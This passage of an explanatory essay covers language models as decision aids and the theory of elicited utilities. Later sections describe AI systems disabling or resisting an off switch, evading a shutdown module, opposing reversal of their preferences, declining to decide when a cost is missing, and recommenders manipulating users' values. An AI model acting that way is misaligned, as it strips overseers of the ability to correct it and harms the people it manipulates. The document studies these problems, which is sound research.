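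It may also be unclear whose preferences they are. Abels and colleagues gave their models 24 different personas, and the values inferred from the games broadly followed the persona instructions. If a short description can change a model's apparent preferences, someone acting for "the model" has to decide whether that means its default behaviour or the persona it has been given.

Choices with real consequences are probably the best place to start. If a model repeatedly picks one task over another and then does it, even when the wording changes and it can decline both, giving it that task has little downside and doesn't require a theory of its welfare. Granting larger requests requires stronger evidence. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, although it found no sign that they actively resisted such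 changes. Treating this opposition as an interest to protect could prevent developers from correcting the values that worried the researchers, such as valuing some human lives more than others.

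## Having a language model decide by stated probabilities and utilities

When a person asks a language model what to do, the answer mixes the model's forecast with whatever utilities it happens to act on. Instead, the model can supply the forecasts, the person can supply the utilities, and a few lines of code can do the arithmetic. Anyone can then see each number and dispute one without redoing the rest.

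Suppose a university adviser is deciding whether to offer extra support to a student who might drop out. The model first lists the uncertain factors. Here there is only one, whether the student gets financial aid, and the model puts the chance at 60%. It gives the student a 10% chance of dropping out with aid and 35% without it, so the overall chance is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.20

The adviser assigns a loss of 100 to support the student didn't need and 1,000 to a dropout that support would have prevented. Offering support has an expected loss of 0.8 × 100 = 80, and not offering it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the program recommends support.

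The adviser might object that places are scarce and that wasting one is really a loss of 400. Offering support then has an expected loss of 320, and the recommendation changes to holding back. If a colleague points out that the university has already refused aid to the student, the estimated chance of dropping out rises to 35%. The expected loss becomes 260 for offering support and 350 for holding back, so support is the better choice again.

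### DeLLMa and the model's own rankings

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) automated all of these steps, including the one that belongs to the user. In its main example, a Californian farmer wants to plant whichever fruit will earn the most revenue next year.

GPT-4 reads a US government report on the fruit market and names the factors that matter, such as drought or a change in the avocado yield, with a few possible values for each. It rates how likely each value is on a six-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program converts these ratings to numbers, treats the factors as independent, and draws possible futures at random.

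GPT-4 then receives batches of 32 combinations of a fruit and a future, and ranks them by how well they serve the farmer's goal. The program turns the rankings into pairwise preferences and fits utilities to them with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. It recommends the fruit with the highest average utility across the sampled futures.

The ranking step is the weak point. The farmer states a goal, and GPT-4 then judges how good each outcome would be without asking about the farmer's circumstances. A farmer who would go bankrupt after one bad harvest should give losses extra weight, but GPT-4 isn't told this when the farmer only asks it to maximise revenue.

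Rankings, like the comparisons used in training, leave out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose avocados have a 40% chance of earning $300,000 and otherwise earn $50,000, while pears earn $100,000 for certain. Avocados earn more on average, at $150,000. But suppose the fitted utilities are evenly spaced, at 1 for a good avocado year, 0.5 for pears and 0 for a bad avocado year. Avocados then have an expected utility of 0.4 and pears 0.5, so the program recommends pears.

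Liu and colleagues compared the models' preferences with people's on 412 pairs. The human annotators agreed with the models 65 to 68% of the time and with one another 67% of the time. The models therefore did about as well as another person would, but the annotators, like the models, were guessing what an imaginary user would prefer. The main tests couldn't reveal the problem either, because they scored each decision by the money it would have made. To do well, GPT-4 only had to predict revenue or share prices, not anyone's values.

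DeLLMa's reported gain in accuracy over other prompting methods was up to 40%. At its best, it chose the right fruit 73.3% of the time and the right stock 64.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% and 35.0% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

These results rest on less evidence than they seem to. The 120 farming problems are all the ways of picking two or more fruits from the same seven in the same year, so a single ranking of those fruits determines the right answer to all of them. A method that could identify only the year's best fruit would get at least 63 of the 120 right. The stock problems likewise use seven stocks in a single month.

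The forecasts also seem to have contributed little. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities for every value, GPT-4's accuracy on the farming problems fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. Claude 3's accuracy fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%.

The gain didn't carry over to every model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *DecisionFlow* that GPT-4o scored 50.8% on the farming problems when simply asked for an answer, but 27.5% and 44.2% with two versions of DeLLMa. It scored 76.7% with their own method, in which the model lists each option's attributes, weights them, drops the minor ones and adds up the rest. But these weights also come from the model, and human checkers found that scoring and filtering was the least accurate step.

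### Letting a person change one number

Later systems give the user more control. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, criticise DeLLMa for depending on utilities that a model makes up. They have a model break a decision into yes-or-no factors and describe in words how likely an outcome is under many combinations of those factors. A program then fits a numerical weight to each factor, and the user can edit the weights. In their loan example, setting the weight of credit history to zero raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. This edit guarantees that credit history is ignored, which a written instruction to ignore it does not.

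However, each weight measures how much a factor affects the probability of approval, so it still combines beliefs and values. One loan officer might remove credit history because he thinks it doesn't predict default, and another because she thinks using it is unfair even if it does. Both make the same edit, but only the first should reverse it if better evidence shows that credit history predicts default.

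*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that builds each recommendation from scored arguments for and against it. Users can change a score or add an argument, and can correct both the general arguments and those for a single case.

Some evidence also supports taking the final choice away from the model. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested this in a simulated coding task with known probabilities. A language model estimated the probabilities, and a standard optimisation program used those estimates to choose. The program's decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities, and better than the model's own choices.

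Vatsa and Eiers also tested simulated telephone support, where they estimated the probabilities from past conversations and counted each customer turn as a cost. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, solved 29% of cases alone and 96% when a controller carried out the precomputed decisions. Describing those decisions in the prompt also improved accuracy, but by less. They found that success depended on making every check, in almost any order, so most of the benefit probably didn't come from careful weighing of costs.

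### Decisions that contradict the stated belief

A model that forecasts and decides in the same answer can let the stakes change its forecast, or it can choose an action that its forecast doesn't support. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) measures these two errors separately and tries to remove them through training.

The cases come from 20 public datasets, ten from each, on subjects from loan defaults to machine failures, and are written out as prose. One case is a 27-year-old student who entered university ranked 120th out of 200, has no scholarship, and passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. The model first estimates the chance that the student will drop out, from a prompt that mentions no decision. It does this five times, and the average serves as its reference belief.

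In a new conversation, the model sees the same evidence along with a decision and its costs. It has to give a probability again and choose an action. Yamin and colleagues used five sets of costs and eight wordings, and asked each question twice, for 16,000 questions in all. The wordings can look very different. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the same decision could appear as:

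- paying 100 for an intervention that averts a loss of 1,100
- betting 100 to win 1,000 if the student drops out
- choosing between a flat fee of 100 and a payment of 1,100 that depends on the student dropping out.

In each case the first action, or the payment that depends on the dropout, is better when the probability is above 0.091. The questions don't include this threshold, so the model has to work it out.

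The first measure is the share of decisions that conflict with the probability in the same answer. If the model gives the student an 80% chance of dropping out and recommends holding back, that counts as an error. The second is how far the probability has moved from the reference belief. Some movement is just random variation between answers, so Yamin and colleagues estimate how much noise alone would produce and remove it:

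Excess distortion = √(average movement² − noise²)

If the average movement is 0.20 and noise alone would produce 0.12, the excess is 0.16. If the noise is larger than the movement, the excess is recorded as zero.

They tested six small open models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without reasoning steps, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the belief they had just stated. Deciding by coin toss would contradict it half the time. The larger models did hardly any better than the smaller ones.

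Beliefs also shifted once payoffs appeared, with an excess distortion of 0.16 to 0.24. A shift of that size could raise a forecast from 10% to well above 17%, the threshold for acting when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The model would then recommend acting, and its answer would look consistent to anyone who hadn't seen the earlier forecast.

Reasoning steps reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The other three models still made errors on 15 to 50% of questions.

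### What training changed

Each training example paired the model's own reference belief with the action that this belief and the stated costs implied. The examples never included what happened to the student or the borrower, because the aim was to make actions follow from beliefs, whatever those beliefs were. Yamin and colleagues trained one version of each model to answer directly and another to reason first. They excluded five datasets from all training and two of the eight wordings from each training run.

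Training the models to answer directly reduced contradictions for every model in every comparison. The improvement carried over to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on unfamiliar datasets was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower.

The models did worse on wordings they had not seen in training. When training left out every version of a type of payoff, such as both the betting and trading versions, the models that answered directly still contradicted themselves on 16 to 43% of questions of that type. Among the six models that reasoned first, the best three made errors on fewer than 2% of questions with familiar wordings. But on unfamiliar types of payoff, three of the six did worse than they had with reasoning but no training.

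Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. In the models that answered directly, training reduced the excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12. This distortion rose by at most 0.02 with new wordings but became two to three times as large with new subjects.

The model's trouble with new wordings matters because an adviser won't describe costs in one of eight set ways. For a choice between two actions, though, the model doesn't need to do the whole calculation. It could extract the two costs from the adviser's description and show them to the adviser. A program could then apply the threshold without error.

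### When a cost is missing

Sometimes the user hasn't given enough information to calculate a decision. To test whether models detect this, Yamin and colleagues replaced the cost of unnecessary support in the student's case with a sentence of similar length saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The prompt still includes the cost of withholding support if the student drops out, which is 1,000. The correct response is to give a probability, report that the cost of unnecessary support is missing, and make no decision.

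Half of the questions in this test were complete, and the rest lacked the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both. When asked for a direct answer, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11 to 43% of cases. A model that always answered "enough information" would have scored 50%, so the untrained models must have reported gaps in some complete questions.

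Training raised the figure to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. But the newly trained models were worse at making the decision when they had both costs. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models. The first gives a probability and checks whether a decision is possible. If it is, the question goes to a second model, which they had trained to reason through complete cases only.

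| System | Correct about what is missing | Decisions that contradict the belief, complete cases | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model, direct answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| One trained model, reasoning first | 59–93% | 9–50% | Lower than direct answers for every model |
| Two trained models | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of the six |

For the smallest Gemma model, the pair did slightly worse than the single model with direct answers.

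The test may overstate how well these models would notice missing information in ordinary conversation. In all eight wordings, every sentence that gives a cost says that one action "leaves you" some amount "worse off" than the other, and none of the irrelevant sentences do. A model could score highly by looking for that phrase, without understanding which costs the decision depends on.

The required answer is also stricter than an adviser would want. If the student has a 90% chance of dropping out, support is the better choice unless unnecessary support costs more than 9,000, since 0.1 × 9,000 = 0.9 × 1,000. The adviser may not know the exact cost, but can probably say that 45 minutes of someone's time is worth less than that. The model would be more useful if it reported this break-even cost instead of declining to decide.

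The study also measures only coherence, not accuracy. A model that gave this student a 5% chance of dropping out and recommended holding back would get full marks, even though the student has failed every course. The study covers only choices between two actions, and Yamin and colleagues leave for future work whether the two-model arrangement helps larger models.

### Larger models and emergency triage

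Larger models seem better at applying the costs they are given. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

The most detailed evidence comes from emergency medicine. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health service descriptions of patients. In more than half of the clear emergencies, the service failed to send the patient to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the descriptions to find out whether the fault lay in the probabilities or the utilities. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for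 the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, whether the patient should seek it.

The models ranked patients well. Given one clear emergency and one patient who didn't need emergency care, models with high reasoning gave the emergency the higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of the other patients. When GPT-5-mini, the model ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on, was told that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, without more false alarms.

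Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital. As they acknowledge, this can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than could be caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of false alarms. The tested models' default decisions, given their stated probabilities, also put more weight on misses than on false alarms. A model with that weighting can still miss emergencies if its probabilities are too low.

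The evidence on clear emergencies is also thin. The 64 emergency cases appear to be four patients, each presented in 16 versions that vary details such as race and sex. Results were similar but weaker in a broader set of 1,248 cases that included borderline patients as emergencies.

The models differed in how closely they followed the stated seriousness of each kind of error. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from a miss being 100 times less serious than a false alarm to 100 times more serious. With reasoning switched on, the GPT and DeepSeek models mostly followed the ratios closely. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to them. The Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the most extreme ratios.

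For most models, 80 to 100% of decisions fitted a single cutoff on the model's own stated probabilities. This test was easier than the one on which the small models did far worse, because the researchers fitted the cutoff to the decisions instead of deriving it from the stated costs.

Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so applying the correct threshold to them could still produce bad decisions. If a hospital considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, it should admit patients whose chance of needing emergency care is above 1/6, or about 17%. Suppose a model gives some patients a 10% chance, but 25% of them actually need emergency care. The hospital should admit them, but applying the threshold to the model's estimate would send them home.

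Yamin and colleagues suggest that hospitals review a sample of local cases and choose the cutoff that would have minimized total cost. In this example, the cutoff would be 10% or lower. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the relationship between its probabilities and the real risk doesn't change.

They also recommend that a system ask for the user's priorities before recommending anything, or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. In an emergency the default is the safer design. If a model gives no recommendation because nobody has specified how bad an unnecessary visit would be, the patient may stay at home.

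## What goes wrong when elicited answers are taken as true

If an adviser puts the loss from a missed dropout at 1,000 and a language model puts the chance of a dropout at 20%, both figures are rough. A program that multiplies them treats both as exact. How much harm this does depends mostly on the options the program is choosing between and how freely it can search.

### Why small errors are often cheap

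Suppose life with her condition is worth 0.70 to the patient who is deciding about an operation, but her assistant has recorded 0.75. The assistant gives bad advice only when the chance of success is between 0.70 and 0.75, and even then she loses at most 0.05. If every chance of success is equally likely, an error of size e changes the advice with probability e and costs e/2 on average when it does:

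Expected loss = e × e/2 = e²/2

An error of 0.05 therefore costs about 0.001, and an error of 0.10 costs 0.005.

Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because expected utility hardly changes near the best choice. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, found it in both scoring rules and decisions that depend on a cutoff. They concluded that eliciting exactly the right probabilities or payoffs is unimportant. They also thought flat maxima might explain how the world keeps working despite so many poor decisions. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that flatness is useful in practice, because people can choose a simpler model and lose little by it.

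The argument holds only when the error is small. If a standard gamble gives 0.90 for someone whose true utility is 0.65, the expected loss is about 0.03, which is 25 times the loss from an error of 0.05. And a small percentage of a large sum is still a lot of money, as von Winterfeldt and Edwards point out. For example, 1% of a billion-dollar decision is $10 million.

The formula also assumes that the error only moves a cutoff between two fixed options. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a slight error can be disastrous for an agent that acts repeatedly. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 100 at most once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. On the way there is a stepping stone that has no value in itself. If someone records the stepping stone as worth 5 per step, a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent earns more by staying there, so it never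 reaches the goal. People could easily make this mistake in an interview, for instance by assigning utility to their savings as well as to what the savings will buy.

### Choosing the option that looks best

Suppose our patient can choose among ten experimental treatments, each really worth 0.60 to her. The assistant's estimates are right on average, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 0.1. But it recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably much too high. On average, it is about 0.75.

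Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed even if none of their estimates is biased. In Smith and Winkler's own illustration, three options have the same true value, and the chosen one looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The effect grows with the number of options:

| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the chosen one (errors of 0.1) |
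|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.154 |
| 100 | 0.251 |

If the treatments are equally good, it doesn't matter which one she gets. The harm comes when the assistant compares the treatment with the highest estimate to an option whose value it knows more accurately. Suppose life with her condition is worth 0.70 and she should refuse all ten treatments. The assistant would wrongly recommend a treatment 16% of the time if it considered only one, but 82% of the time if it considered all ten, because only one estimate has to be above 0.70.

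The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, published in 2007, show this pattern. The disappointment also depends on errors that differ between options. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount because they share one wrong utility, picking the highest doesn't make that error larger.

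The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. In a simple version, let m be the average value of such treatments, t the standard deviation of their true values, and s the standard deviation of the errors. Then

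Adjusted estimate = m + (t² / (t² + s²)) × (estimate − m)

If m is 0.60 and both t and s are 0.1, the adjustment halves an estimate's distance from the average. An estimate of 0.75 becomes 0.675, so the assistant advises against the treatment. It now recommends a treatment only if the original estimate was above 0.80, which reduces its mistakes from 82% to 21% of cases. However, it will sometimes reject a good treatment. If a treatment's true value is 0.78 and the assistant estimates it correctly, the adjustment lowers that estimate to 0.69. The assistant also needs to know m and t, which is difficult if nobody has tried similar treatments.

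### Outcomes nobody asked about

A questioner can accurately measure every outcome on a list and still leave something off the list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete list. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100.

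The designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 2 each, while diversity and wellbeing start at 6.8 each, for a total utility of about 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, total utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than where it started.

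Their main theorem gives the conditions under which pursuing any incomplete list eventually reduces utility below any level you choose:

- More of each attribute is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set.
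- At least one attribute missing from the list can fall far enough.

If these conditions hold, a better optimisation method won't help, because the problem is the agent's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the second condition holds when the utility added by each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute falls towards zero. They also assume that utility and resource use are sums over the attributes, and that increasing any attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources.

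The third condition limits the damage in many real cases. In the example, diversity and wellbeing can't fall below 0, so utility never falls below 14.1. A single choice between two options is also much safer than the theorem might suggest. If the questioner forgot to ask our patient about scarring, the omission matters only if scarring would have changed her decision. An assistant that manages her care for a year is closer to the agent in the theorem. If it knows only about her life expectancy and her pain, it has a reason to fill all her free time with appointments.

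We can't prevent this just by making the list longer if *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is right to assume that what a designer wants is too complex to write down exactly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other solutions. One is to have the agent avoid changing anything that isn't on the list. Any gain on the listed items is then a real gain, but it is hard to avoid changing things that nobody has named.

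The other is for the person to keep revising the list, at each step telling the agent to pursue the attributes where more resources would currently add the most utility. In the website example, the designers should have the system pursue revenue and engagement until all four attributes are equal, then stop it. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it can waste resources, the only plan safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

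### Why certainty removes the reason to accept correction

People can revise a system's goals only if the system lets them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system whose goal is to help a person has a reason to let that person stop it. In the game, the system can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

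Suppose the system believes there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. The person knows which it is.

| What the system does | If the action is worth +1 | If the action is worth −1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the action and waits | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

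Waiting is best, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. In general, the gain over the better of the other two choices is the smaller of these two numbers:

- the chance that the action is good, times its average benefit if it is
- the chance that it is bad, times its average harm if it is.

Here these are 0.6 and 0.4, so the gain is 0.4.

Now suppose the person once told the system that the action was worth +1, and the system treats this as settled. It expects a value of 1 whether it acts or waits, so it gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks there is a 5% chance that the person will stop a good action by mistake, waiting is worth only 0.95, and the system has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system certain of the person's utilities will defer only if the person never makes mistakes.

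A system that is unsure can tolerate some mistakes. Let p be the chance that the action is good, and suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth

p × (1 − e) − (1 − p) × e = p − e

while acting is worth 2p − 1. When p is at least one half, waiting is therefore better than acting if e is less than 1 − p. In other words, the system should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 0.6, it would defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at p = 0.99, only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

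A system is sometimes right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The problem arises when a system is much more confident than its evidence justifies. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person who communicates preferences imperfectly to a system that learns from them. If the person isn't fully rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

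In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, so designers can't solve this problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. A less confident system had more reason to wait for the person's decision but was worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The model assumes that waiting has no drawbacks and that the person's decision is the only source of information. If there are other sources, the system might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and decide for itself.

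### When the uncertainty is itself wrong

The off-switch result depends on the system having the right beliefs about what the person might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch is needed most when this isn't true. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which it is. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate the −50 as +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2 either way. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs everything the person can gain in the other cases.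 Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to follow it.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. In the off-switch example, suppose the right prior is 60% but the system starts with 99.9%, perhaps because someone told it that the action was good. The person, who is wrong 5% of the time, tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, a system that started at 60% would now assign a 7% chance to the action being good, and would stop. The system that started at 99.9% would still put the chance at 98%, so it would treat the command as a mistake. A system can also misunderstand the command. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes one that consistently misreads a supervisor's action as a wish to stay in a particular state, and so overvalues that state.

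Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that overrides the rest of the system. In the example, this would turn the expected loss into an expected gain of 0.9. But a faulty system may still find a way around the module. A large reward for shutting down would lead even a system without the error to shut itself down. Compensating the system for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the module would leave it worse off, because the system will avoid the module for even a tiny benefit.

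### Answers chosen for their effect

Someone who knows how a system will use an answer may have a reason not to answer truthfully. Suppose our patient says 0.90 in a standard gamble, and the assistant's correction for the usual biases turns this into 0.65. If she knows about the correction and wants the assistant to use 0.90, she should say about 0.99. An assistant that assumes she answered honestly would be right only by accident, and it would badly misjudge the next patient, who hasn't heard of the correction.

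The incentive is stronger when several people share a system. Three advisers judge how many times worse a missed dropout is than unnecessary support, and their honest answers are 5, 8 and 14. If the program uses the average, it gets 9, but the third adviser can raise that to the 14 she wants by answering 29. If the program uses the middle answer, 8, she can't change it by exaggerating. As long as each adviser just wants a result close to their own view, none of them gains by lying. The drawback is that the middle answer stays at 8 even if the third adviser honestly thinks a missed dropout is 100 times worse.

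*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this standard to training. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. This requirement is strict, so the paper also defines a weaker version that allows a small incentive to misreport.

### Systems that change what people want

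A person can also answer honestly after the system has changed her values. If our patient's operation has an 80% chance of success and she assigns a utility of 0.70 to life with her condition, she should have the operation. An assistant scored on her later satisfaction might instead reassure her until she values that life at 0.90, then advise against operating. Forgoing the operation raises her expected utility by 0.10 under her new values but lowers it by 0.10 under her old ones. Her new answer is sincere, so asking her again would only support the advice.

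In the main example of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a recommender system can either leave a user, Bob, alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him three scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his scores, each given at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

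A system could instead rely on what the person wanted at the start. This protects Bob if he doesn't yet believe in conspiracies, but if he does, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content and never help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences, which might encourage unhealthy thoughts that the user would otherwise have come to question.

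They compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, including these two. All eight either reward the system for some undesirable influence on people or are so cautious that the system can't do anything in many situations. Shortening the system's planning period reduces some incentives to influence people but can create others.

We can't tell from the scores which kind of influence is bad. A patient who hates her first session of physiotherapy and is glad of every later one could have the same scores as Bob. Most people would want an assistant to encourage her, but would object to what the recommender does to Bob. The cases differ in how the change comes about and whether the person would accept that process, and a utility for each outcome doesn't include either.

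### Treating an answer as evidence

The most general remedy is to treat an answer as evidence about what someone wants instead of as a definition of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, do this for a designer who writes down a reward function. They assume that the designer tested it in certain situations and chose something that worked well there. The probability that the designer would state a given reward function is proportional to

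exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

where β is how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function, given the one the designer stated.

For example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer forgot about. The stated reward gives lava a value of 0, but −10 or +10 would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the 0 is not evidence of how the designer values lava. Similarly, if our patient valued life with her condition at 0.70 when the only alternatives were recovery and death, we can't infer from her answer how bad a stroke would be.

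A robot that recognises its uncertainty about the reward may still cross the lava. Suppose crossing saves it 2 points, and it considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for the lava itself. The average of these values is 0, so a robot that maximises expected utility crosses to gain the 2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward function. Crossing then scores 2 − 10 = −8, so the robot goes around.

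In simulations with lava on 5% of the map, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no category for lava and saw only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier labelled the terrain first. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. For robots using the method, the labels made it harder to infer a suitable reward function and to judge how uncertain to be about it.

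The main drawback of planning for the worst case is excessive caution. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Worst-case planning also requires a reference point, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we set one option to 0 under every possible reward function, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. The reference point therefore determines what the robot does when in doubt.

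The method also requires the true reward function to be among its candidates. It assumes a simple pattern of errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left consistent biases and tests with real designers to future work. Consistent biases matter for utilities because errors in standard gambles tend to go in one direction. An assistant that treats an answer of 0.90 as "0.90 give or take 0.05" will give almost no weight to 0.65.

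### Finding what would reverse the decision

A less demanding approach is to keep the answers as they are and calculate how far each would have to move to change the choice. For the adviser's student, offering support had an expected loss of 80, compared with 200 for holding back. To reverse this, one of three things would have to happen:

- The chance of dropping out falls from 20% to about 9%.
- The loss from unnecessary support rises from 100 to 250.
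- The loss from a missed dropout falls from 1,000 to 400.

The adviser can now judge whether any of these is realistic without defending an exact number. When more than two events are possible, the probabilities can change in many directions at once. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* gives an algorithm for finding the smallest change that makes a different option best.

Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that would change the decision. Support would still be better if only the chance of dropping out changed to 14%, or if only the loss from unnecessary support changed to 170. But with both changes, its expected loss would be 0.86 × 170 = 146, compared with 140 for holding back. Pharmac's *Sensitivity Analysis*, guidance from New Zealand's medicines-funding agency, warns that varying one number at a time can underestimate the overall uncertainty for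 this reason. Varying several together is more realistic but harder to present and interpret.

A more basic weakness of the method, as *Deterministic, Threshold and Scenario Analyses* points out, is that a threshold shows where the preferred choice changes but not how plausible that value is. Someone still has to judge whether unnecessary support could cost 250. The calculation also tests only the numbers it contains, so it can't reveal an outcome that everyone forgot.

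### Asking in two ways and going back

A second question can reveal errors that the first one hides if it is prone to different errors. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has a designer write a separate reward function for each situation, then combines them as independent evidence of what the designer wants. If two answers have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.07.

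Combining several answers doesn't correct an error they share. Two standard gambles may both give 0.90 for a patient whose true utility is 0.65, and an assistant that treats their errors as independent will become more confident in the wrong number. It would learn more from one standard gamble and one trade-off question, because their biases differ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using their method well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method to ask them. Sensitivity analysis can help the assistant decide whether to ask. Suppose the student's chance of dropping out could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. Support is then better across this whole range if unnecessary support costs less than about 176, and worse across the whole range if it costs more than about 333. An adviser who is sure the cost is below 150 doesn't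 need to be more precise, but one who thinks it might be 250 should think further about the cost or look for a better forecast.

Asking the person again is least helpful when the system has already influenced her. Keeping our patient's old answer could lock in a view she has good reasons to give up, but using her new one could reward the assistant for persuading her. The assistant could show her both answers and ask what changed her mind. It would probably be safer if somebody else asked, and if the assistant's score didn't depend on the patient's answers.
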